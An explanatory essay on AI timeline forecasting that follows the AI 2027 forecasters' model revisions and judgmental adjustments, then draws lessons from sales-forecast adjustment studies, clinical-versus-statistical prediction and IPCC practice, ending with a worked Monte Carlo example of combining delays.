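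In their reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several mistakes, paid the physicist a $500 reward and dropped one of their arguments for shortening doublings. They defended the assumed ceiling on RE-Bench because known solutions scored twice as high as the level at which the physicist's curve flattened. On the main complaint, they answered that nobody has data on many of the factors that decide when coding will be automated, and that a forecaster who leaves those factors out is also guessing about them. They considered their model the least bad one available and thought publishing it at least let others see and criticise the reasoning.

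Thompson and Smith reject that last defence in general, because the best available model may still be too poor to base a decision on. How good it must be depends on the decision. Lifland's main claim was that an SC by 2027 was a serious possibility, and his revised model still gave it a chance of roughly 25% to 40%. That claim holds even if the model is off by a year or two. A company that wanted to know whether to expect an SC in 2028 or 2030 needed much more accuracy than the model had.

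METR's later measurements support each side on a different point. The physicist thought the forecasters should have used the long-run doubling time, then about seven months, instead of the 4.5 months they chose. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, they grew from 15 minutes in March 2025 to about 8 hours by November 2026. That would be five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months, which is much closer to the forecasters' figure than to the long-run trend.

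It is still disputed whether each doubling takes less time than the last. Five doublings take 22.5 months at a constant 4.5 months each, and about 18 months if each is 10% shorter than the one before. The observed 20 months lies between the two. But with the forecasters' AI speed-ups included, the version with shortening doublings progressed too fast. The physicist calculated that, with Jurkovic's median settings, it would have reached the horizon required for an SC in mid-2026.

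Lifland has since made the role of judgement more explicit. In December 2025 he and his co-authors added a notice to the old forecast saying that it relied substantially on intuition. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview from August 2026, he explained how he set the shape of the curve in the newer model. He wrote down how much harder he thought some increases in horizon were than others, without looking at what this implied for the curve, and then chose settings that roughly matched. He also gave a little weight to how well the curve fitted the past. This gave a 90% chance that doublings get shorter, compared with 45% in the first model. The 90% is still one person's opinion, although not looking at the implications made it harder for him to steer towards a preferred date.

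The exchange also shows how hard it is to judge an error's importance soon after learning of it. Lifland and Kokotajlo first wrote that the criticisms would not significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later added that they plausibly would. By July 2025 he had moved his median for AI that matches top experts from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down.

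### The published adjustments

Most of these forecasters have published their final view next to the model's output. The table gives the adjustments to the date of coding automation, including those of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch who took part in the 2025 forecast.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Model's output | After adjustment | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
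| Lifland, April 2025 | SC | December 2028 | 2030 | the model might be confused or missing factors; other methods gave later dates |
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | SC | 2027 | 2028 | factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | SC | 2032 | 2033 | the same |
| Lifland, December 2025 | AC | late 2030 | mid-2032 | unknown errors; shortage of data |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | same median, wider on both sides | reasons for earlier and later dates roughly balanced |
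| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AC | the model's median | one month earlier, slightly more confident | several methods agreed |
| Halstead, August 2026 | AC | 70% by January 2030, nearly 90% by January 2035 | 60% and 80% | unknown factors; model seemed overconfident |

All the forecasters except Kokotajlo moved their forecasts later. The one-year shifts by Jurkovic and FutureSearch are hard to assess because the document gives no separate reasons for them. Lifland explained his shifts more fully. In December 2025 he thought the rebuilt model was less likely than the old one to contain simple bugs, because his group had tested it more. He said he wanted a smaller allowance for unknown errors. He also expected that treating data properly would make the forecast slightly later. His 90th percentile moved from 2062 to 2085, while his 10th percentile was mid-2027.

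In December, Kokotajlo's intuition was that an AC could not be more than five years away, and he had private information that pointed to earlier dates. But he also thought that companies had recently gained speed by rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and that they could not keep scaling it so fast. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He put the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 at 9%, and the chance that it still would not exist in 2050 at 6%.

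In August 2026 Kokotajlo became more confident because three methods of estimating what an AC requires had given nearly the same date. Lifland and colleagues describe the methods as extrapolating the time horizon, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. A fourth estimate, based on the pace of *AI 2027*, was between mid-2027 and early 2028.

Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they could have failed independently. Ord and colleagues require the same when they recommend backing up one argument with another. Kokotajlo's first three methods all used the same model, with the same projections of computing power and staff and the same treatment of AI's help with research. An error in any of these would have shifted all three dates. Evidence from the following months suggests there was such an error, since the model badly underestimated how much AI was already speeding up research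 at Anthropic.

Besides the low projections of investment, Halstead's list of omissions included early results from a test of research taste, which suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 was already level with human experts. Accounting for either would bring an AC forward. But he also thought that companies might soon find it harder to make AI systems truthful and well aligned than to make them technically able, which could slow the growth of uplift. His final figures were later than the model's, so he must have given the unknown factors on his list and the possible alignment bottleneck more weight than the two omissions that favoured an earlier date.

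### Faster progress after coding is automated

The same forecasters mostly adjust in the opposite direction for the period after an AC arrives. In December 2025 Lifland raised the chance of getting from an AC to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The model covers only software, and Lifland expected AI to speed up chip design and manufacture too, and eventually the rest of the economy. These take longer than software research, so they add more to the three-year figure than to the one-year figure. He still thought allowing for unknown errors would tend to lengthen this period, but he considered the reasons to shorten it stronger.

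The two adjustments partly cancel. In January 2026, Lifland's median for an AC was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work was about a year and a half earlier. His two medians were therefore roughly three years closer together than the model's.

Kokotajlo also moved probability from slow to fast progress after an AC. He doubted the model's link between an AC arriving early and progress being fast afterwards. If an AC arrives late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then, and he thought progress could be extremely fast.

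For each simulated run, Halstead set a random maximum length for the period between an AC and expert-level AI, to represent the automation of chip-making. The maximum was equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited. If the period originally took eight years, it would have a 50% chance of staying at eight, a 25% chance of dropping to five and a 25% chance of dropping to two. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for this period, because real research has more steps that must happen in sequence than the model represents.

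His group had recently found one such step. Until August 2026, the model let companies benefit from better algorithms without taking time to retrain their systems. Adding that time made the period after an AC somewhat longer and very fast runs less common. A forecaster who had been allowing for training time by hand should have reduced that allowance when the model changed.

### The update of November 2026

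Lifland and colleagues replaced their August adjustments on 10 November, when they published new forecasts after METR's investigation at Anthropic. They calculated that AI was accelerating progress by as much as the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted for five months later. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. All the authors now give 2027 for such an AI if nobody deliberately slows the work. This implies an AC by 2027 as well, since a system able to replace all researchers can also replace the programmers among them.

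The forecasters wrote the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but they thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. A reader might reasonably think this more likely than they do, given how their first judgement of the physicist's criticisms turned out.

Others have updated less. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of full research automation in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. Zvi also points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates shift the dates a lot. If Naam is right that METR's benchmark greatly overstates what AI can do on real work, that is a theory error in Ord and colleagues' sense, because every model anchored to the benchmark shares it. The estimate for Anthropic partly avoids this objection because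 it measures how fast models improve, but it still relies on benchmarks to do so.

The surprise was widespread. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### The record of earlier forecasts

When its authors graded *AI 2027* in August 2026, they found that progress had moved at about 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Their estimate of AI's uplift to research lowered the result, partly because they had revised their view of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In November, AI's contribution to research was ahead of schedule. Even without that revision, a pace of 70% to 90% would have been a small error by the standards of this field.

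Lifland's first adjustment shows how hard it is to score these forecasts before the milestone arrives. In December 2025 he was glad to have moved his SC date from 2028 to 2030, because the rebuilt model gave an even later date. But that compared one model with another, and Thompson and Smith warn against this kind of test because both models may be wrong. A year later, the unadjusted 2028 looks closer than 2030. The April model's date was early partly because of a bug, so this does not vindicate it. But by Lifland's own current estimate, his adjustments for unknown errors have so far made his forecasts worse. In December 2025 he gave only a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027, and he now expects one by the end of that year.

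Forecasters who extended recent trends have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who built a well-known timeline model in 2020, predicted what METR's longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because progress had recently been faster, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by early March her forecasts for software engineering seemed much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The best systems are now at about 40 hours, her 80th percentile for the end of the year, so her upward adjustment was too small.

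Older models based on computing power have erred in both directions. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and expected human-level AI by 2010, which was too early. In 1999 he revised this to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 to choose the late 2020s, and both have kept to that. Cotra's 2020 model had a median of 2050, and Davidson's later one gave 2040. If the forecasts of late 2026 are even roughly right, Moravec's revised date and both newer models' dates were too late, and the simple comparisons from around 2000 did better than the detailed models of the 2020s. That would fit Thompson and Smith's point that adding detail to a model can make it less accurate. But three early forecasts are too few to prove this, and people remember the early forecasts that now look good.

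### Longer, or only wider?

Ord and colleagues agreed that, in general, extra uncertainty could just as well lower a risk as raise it, so their formula does not imply that model errors make an event later or less likely. Their own correction is upwards only because they deal with probabilities so close to zero that almost any alternative is higher.

Allowing for model error can make a timeline longer or shorter, depending on what the forecaster would believe without the model. The table combines a model that has a 30% chance of being seriously wrong with each of two fallback views. All the figures are invented for illustration.

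| Milestone reached by the end of | Model | Wider fallback | Model and wider fallback | Later fallback | Model and later fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 20% | 13% | 5% | 8.5% |
| 2030 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 42.5% |
| 2035 | 90% | 70% | 84% | 45% | 76.5% |

The wider fallback enlarges both tails and leaves the median at 2030, while the later one moves the median to about 2031 and makes early dates less likely. Kokotajlo's adjustment in December 2025 resembles the first case, because he intuitively expected earlier dates than his model gave. Lifland's resembles the second, because he thought other methods gave later dates.

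There are some reasons to expect that unknown errors make the model's forecasts too early. Correcting the known errors in the April 2025 model mostly moved its forecasts later. Two of the May changes only added uncertainty about an input, and both moved the medians one to three months later. Research also has many steps that can hold up the rest, and a modeller is more likely to forget one of these than to invent one.

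The known errors are not a random sample, though. The April forecast was famous for its early date, so critics had more reason to look for mistakes that made it too early than for mistakes that made it too late. The largest known error in the rebuilt model made its forecast too late, and it came to light only when METR gained access to Anthropic's internal data. Cotra's and Davidson's models also underestimated the growth of effective compute. These cases do not support a standing rule of adding a year or two for unknown errors.

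They do support a much wider range. Between April 2025 and November 2026, one small group's central dates for automating coding varied from 2027 to 2032, and much of that variation came from changes to its own models. A forecaster in December 2025 with a median of 2030 should therefore have allowed for errors of several years in either direction. To move the median later as well, the forecaster would have needed a specific reason, such as Lifland's point about data.

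By late 2026, a forecast of December 2027 can be too late by at most a year, but it can be too early by decades. Even a forecaster who thinks errors in both directions are equally likely must therefore widen the range mostly toward later dates, which makes the average date later but leaves the median in 2027.

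## Combining adjustments and justifying them

Forecasters use their judgement to change a model's output when they add a year for scarce chips or widen a range because the model may be wrong. Nobody can yet check whether such changes improve AI timelines, because the milestones have not arrived. But businesses adjust their sales forecasts in much the same way, and they find out within weeks whether the adjustments helped.

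### What sales forecasts show

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, including a food manufacturer and a national retailer. In each company, software forecast a product's sales from its past sales, and planners then adjusted the forecast for things the software did not account for, such as a coming promotion. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones.

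*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives the share of adjustments that at least went in the right direction. The planners adjusted about a fifth of the forecasts, so these figures rest on roughly 12,500 adjustments. "Large" means larger than the median adjustment in the same direction at the same company.

| Adjustment | Right direction, three manufacturers | Right direction, retailer |
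|---|---|---|
| Small increase | 55% | 36% |
| Large increase | 74% | 61% |
| Small decrease | 63% | 77% |
| Large decrease | 79% | 82% |

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, explain why large adjustments improved accuracy more than small ones. Planners make large changes only when they have solid information, because they will have to answer for them if they are wrong. They often make small changes to look busy or to hedge when the information is poor. Increases did badly because planners and their marketing colleagues were too optimistic about promotions. The manufacturers' adjustments cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Making only the decreases would have cut it by more than 20 points.

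The retailer's increases doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. This was partly because its planners often estimated the stock needed to keep shops from running out, which is more than they expected to sell, and called both numbers "forecasts". The AI forecasters had a similar problem, finding in 2026 that some of them were assuming no slowdown and others were not.

Simple rules for correcting the planners' adjustments had mixed results. On data set aside for testing, halving every increase reduced the average error at both the manufacturers and the retailer, but ignoring the increases reduced it further. Halving the decreases made the forecasts worse. Dropping the smallest half of all adjustments did not help either, because a few large increases did the most damage and most of the small decreases were in the right direction.

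*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), the largest analysis, is less encouraging about judgement. It combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Increases again tended to reduce accuracy, while decreases improved it, especially large ones. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed instead to react to irrelevant cues. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for the planners' bias did help.

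### When to overrule a formula

Psychologists have long studied a starker choice, between a formula and an expert. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The experts had at least the same facts as the formula, and in most studies they had more. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies and the expert in 8, and they did about equally well in the other 64. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

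Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book on the subject prompted many of these studies, also gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster then hears that the professor has just broken a leg. The forecaster should ignore the 90%, because broken legs are so rare that nobody in the formula's data had one, and so the formula has no term for them.

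If a model predicts that someone will go out for the evening, a forecaster can justify overriding it by knowing that the person has a broken leg and how a broken leg affects an evening out. A blockade of Taiwan that had already begun, or a law in force against fully automated AI research, would justify overriding an AI forecast in the same way. If a blockade is only a possibility, the forecaster should give it a probability and average the forecasts with and without it. A feeling that research always turns out harder than expected doesn't justify an override, because research was just as hard in the years that produced the trend.

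A broken leg can also justify an earlier date. METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was a broken leg of this kind for anyone who had simply extended the time-horizon trend.

Experts probably see too many exceptions to the formula. If they were good at telling real exceptions from false ones, their extra information should have let them beat the formula in far more than 8 of 136 studies.

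Statistics can inform a forecast of the automation of AI research even though it will happen only once. Grove and Meehl answer the common objection that statistics cannot apply to a unique case with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one bullet in six chambers and one with five. The prisoner would be foolish not to count the bullets. They accept that it is hard to decide which group of past cases a unique case belongs to. For example, a forecaster who asks how often AI timeline models have been seriously wrong will get a high figure from models that predicted dates decades away, and a lower one from extrapolations of a benchmark over a year.

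However, their results do not show that a forecaster should trust a capability model over judgement, because the formulas in those studies had track records with many patients, students or prisoners, while no capability model has had its predicted date for an Automated Coder (AC) tested.

### How climate scientists discount their models

The 2013 *Summary for Policymakers* from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) kept the climate models' 90% ranges but lowered the confidence attached to them. For example, it gives a range of 2.6 to 4.8°C for warming by the end of the century if emissions stay very high, but calls that range only "likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 66%.

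This discount is larger than it may appear. If errors follow a bell curve and the chance is exactly 66%, a true 90% range would be about 1.7 times as wide, or roughly 1.8 to 5.6°C. The size of the discount also depends partly on the IPCC's terminology. Researchers at the London School of Economics point out that the IPCC's scale has no level between "very likely" at 90% and "likely" at 66%, so an expert who thought the chance was 80% had no level that matched.

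For 2016 to 2035, the IPCC went further and lowered the models' range itself, to 0.3–0.7°C. It had specific evidence for this. Hawkins's *Near-term global surface temperature projections in IPCC AR5* compares the models' results with other estimates, including one that takes the models' trend but starts it from the temperature observed in 2012. The IPCC did not extend the reduction to mid-century, because scientists did not understand the causes well enough to say how long they would last. It also stated that the near-term range was conditional on no major volcanic eruption.

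In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC replaced much of this judgement with calculation. It narrowed the models' range by constraining them with observed temperatures, then averaged the result with that of a simpler model. An AI forecaster can similarly give more weight to the simulation runs that best match recent measurements, and less to runs that predicted much slower or faster progress than has occurred.

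### What carries over to AI

AI forecasters probably also make small, poorly supported changes and get confused about what the number means. But large adjustments may not have the advantage they had in sales forecasts, where they were better because planners expected to answer for them within weeks. Someone who adds five years to an AI timeline may not have to answer for it until the 2030s, so the size of the change is weak evidence of how good the reasons are.

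The direction of the bias does not carry over either. A sales planner hopes for high sales, but AI forecasters may hope for early dates or for late ones. The best evidence on their past errors suggests that they underestimated AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares predictions made in 2022 with the scores AI systems later reached on three benchmarks. Experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, had given them 9%, 7% and 20%. However, a forecaster can underestimate test scores while overestimating what they mean for real work.

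Correcting for bias worked in the 2025 analysis, but it requires a record of past errors, and nobody has one for AI milestones. The nearest substitute is to predict quantities that become known within months, such as time horizons or chip production, and score those predictions with and without the adjustment. The comparison should also include a simple baseline. At the retailer, assuming that next week's sales would equal last week's gave a smaller average error than either the software or the planners.

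### Is the factor already in the trend?

AI companies had shortages, failed experiments and slow approvals throughout the years from which forecasters measure their trends. The measured growth is what remained after these delays. If friction took away a share f₀ of potential progress in the past and will take a share f₁ in future, the forecaster should multiply the growth rate in the trend by

(1 − f₁) / (1 − f₀)

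Suppose friction slowed progress by 20% in the past and will slow it by 30% from now on. The rate of progress then falls from 80% to 70% of what it would be without friction, a drop of an eighth, and a wait of 36 months becomes 41. A forecaster who takes the full 30% off the trend gets 51 months, which counts the old friction twice because the trend already includes it.

The same mistake can make a forecast too early. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model assumed that people alone had produced current progress, and then added the help that AI would give. Once AI was contributing noticeably, this counted part of its help twice. The model's developers removed the assumption because it would have made the AC date too early.

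### Will it bind harder, and will anything relieve it?

To justify an adjustment, a forecaster needs a reason to expect the obstacle to be worse in future than it was while the trend was forming. The supply of logic dies is a good example, because AI chips cannot keep taking a larger share of production forever. If newly added computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and each chip improves by 35% a year, AI's need for production capacity grows 1.85-fold a year. If total capacity grows by 20% a year, AI's share of it rises about 1.5-fold a year and, from 12% in 2025, would reach 100% around 2030. The adjustment therefore applies from around 2030, and there is little reason to slow a forecast for 2028.

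The forecaster should then ask who would gain from removing the obstacle, and how long it would take them. When chip packaging was scarce, TSMC earned more by expanding capacity, which it did within two years. Power shortages led companies to generate their own electricity. High prices do much less to relieve a shortage of something nobody can buy, such as the time a long training run takes.

Forecasters need to estimate how long an obstacle will last as well as how severe it will be, because its duration has a large effect on the size of the adjustment. If a shortage halves the pace of progress for 18 months and then ends, every milestone reached after that arrives nine months late. If the pace never recovers, a milestone that was five years away when the shortage began arrives five years late.

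### Does it share a cause with another factor?

A loss of investor confidence would leave an AI company with fewer chips, fewer new staff and fewer experiments. A forecaster who adds a separate delay for each of these counts one event three times. The sales planners had the same difficulty. According to the 2006 paper, none of the four companies estimated the effect of each source of information separately, which can lead planners to count some sources twice and miss others. Listing causes is safer than listing symptoms, because all the effects of each cause can then be considered together.

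Separate factors can also be correlated. The IPCC's *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* combines the uncertainties in the components of aviation's effect on climate by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. With this rule, uncertainties of 6 and 8 months combine to 10 months. The rule assumes that the errors are independent, and the IPCC warns that they may not be. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the combined uncertainty is 14 months.

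### Speed-ups and signs of error

Obstacles are easier to list than speed-ups because researchers have already experienced many delays, while a speed-up may depend on a discovery that nobody has made yet. A forecaster can correct for this by looking for a possible speed-up to set against each delay. For a chip shortage, that might be a new way to run the same AI on fewer chips, and for a pause, it would be a race between governments. Some of these speed-ups will deserve little weight, but the forecaster will at least have considered them.

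Forecasters should also state what would show each adjustment to be wrong, and by when. Someone who expects growth in computing power to halve from 2029 could commit in advance to dropping the adjustment if newly added computing power is still growing 2.5-fold a year at the end of 2029. Without such a commitment, they can easily postpone the predicted slowdown by a year each time it fails to appear.

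About 32% of the adjustments by the manufacturers' sales planners went in the wrong direction. The rate was 33% just after such a mistake, so the planners seem to have learned nothing from it. In a survey that Fildes and Goodwin cite, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

In its guidance for authors on treating uncertainty, the IPCC warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to earlier estimates. It suggests that everyone write down their own assessment before the discussion starts. AI forecasters who publish together could do the same and print the separate numbers.

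An allowance for unknown errors is the hardest adjustment to test, because no single observation can rule them out. Its size should be based on how far off the model and others like it have been before, and the allowance should shrink if the model's short-term predictions keep coming true.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2027 wants to know when an AI company will hand all its research coding to AI. All the inputs in this example are invented.

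| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Capability model | median wait of 36 months, 10th percentile 18, 90th percentile 72 |
| Compute slowdown | 50% chance that progress runs at half pace from January 2029 |
| Adoption lag | 6 months between a capable system and the handover |
| Pause | 20% chance that all progress stops for 12 months from January 2029 |
| Model failure | 20% chance; the wait then has a median of 60 months, 10th percentile 15, 90th percentile 240 |

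The forecaster first checks for double counting. The model extends a trend from years when computing power grew fast, so it does not already include the slowdown. The adoption lag belongs in the forecast only because the milestone is an actual handover, rather than a system that could do the work. The figures for model failure are the forecaster's estimates of the real date with all obstacles included, so the other delays are not added to them.

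Each run of the simulation then follows one possible future. In one run, the model gives a wait of 40 months, and both the slowdown and the pause happen. The first 24 months pass at full speed. The other 16 months of progress take 32 months at half pace, the pause adds 12 and adoption adds 6, so the handover comes after 74 months. In another run, the model gives 20 months, so a capable system exists before 2029 and neither the slowdown nor the pause can delay it. Adoption adds 6 months, and the handover comes after 26.

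The next table shows the results over all such futures as the forecaster adds one factor at a time. The two sets of waits in the inputs follow lognormal distributions, meaning the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve.

| Factors included | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 18 months | 36 months | 72 months |
| and the compute slowdown | 18 | 40 | 97 |
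| and the adoption lag | 24 | 46 | 103 |
| and the possible pause | 24 | 49 | 106 |
| and the chance of model failure | 23 | 50 | 125 |

The median moves from the end of 2029 to early 2031, and the 90th percentile from the end of 2032 to spring 2037. The adoption lag is the only factor that moves the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile equally. The slowdown has no effect on the 10th percentile, a small effect on the median and a large one on the 90th percentile, because progress towards later milestones spends longer at half pace. Allowing for model failure adds only a month to the median but 19 months to the 90th percentile. It also brings the 10th percentile forward, because the model may underestimate the pace of progress.

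### Adding the delays instead

Many people would skip the simulation and add up the delays. The slowdown, if it happens, moves the model's median by 12 months, adoption takes 6, the pause takes 12, and the median wait is 24 months longer than the model's if the model fails, for a total of 54 months. A more careful forecaster would first multiply each delay by its probability, which gives 6 + 6 + 2.4 + 4.8, or about 19 months.

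| Method | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Add every delay in full to all dates | 90 months | 126 months |
| Add every delay, weighted by its probability | 55 | 91 |
| Simulate them together | 50 | 125 |

Adding the delays in full puts the median more than three years too late because it assumes that they all happen. In the simulation, the slowdown and the pause both happen in only a tenth of the runs in which the model is sound. Adding the delays in full gets the 90th percentile almost right, but only by coincidence. Weighting the delays by probability brings the median to within five months of the simulated one but leaves the 90th percentile almost three years too early. Shifting the whole forecast by a single number of months cannot get both right, since the simulation moves the median by 14 months and the 90th percentile by 53.

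A forecaster without a simulation could still do better than adding the adjustments together. A small spreadsheet is enough to list the four combinations of slowdown and pause, with the delay and probability of each.

The structure of the example also rests on judgement, so the forecaster should see how much the answer depends on it.

| Change to the example | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
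| None | 50 months | 125 months |
| The model already included the slowdown, so the forecaster leaves it out | 46 | 99 |
| The pause happens only if the slowdown does | 50 | 126 |
| The slowdown has an 80% chance if progress is slow and 20% if it is fast | 52 | 136 |
| There is a 30% chance that progress is 1.5 times as fast as in the model | 45 | 117 |

Counting the slowdown twice would therefore push the 90th percentile back by more than two years. Someone who looked only at the median would see a difference of four months and might not notice the mistake.

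Linking the pause to the slowdown has little effect here because the pause is short and unlikely. Linking the slowdown to slow progress matters more, adding 11 months to the 90th percentile, and is also more plausible. Investors are more likely to stop paying for chips if AI disappoints them, so growth in computing power would tend to slow in the futures where the milestone is already late. "Slow" in that row means the half of the model's runs with a wait of more than 36 months, and the slowdown is still 50% likely overall.

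The last row adds a speed-up that the original list of factors omitted. It moves the median by five months, more than the pause and the chance of model failure combined. A forecaster who gave the speed-up a 30% chance but listed only delays would have published a later date than their beliefs implied.
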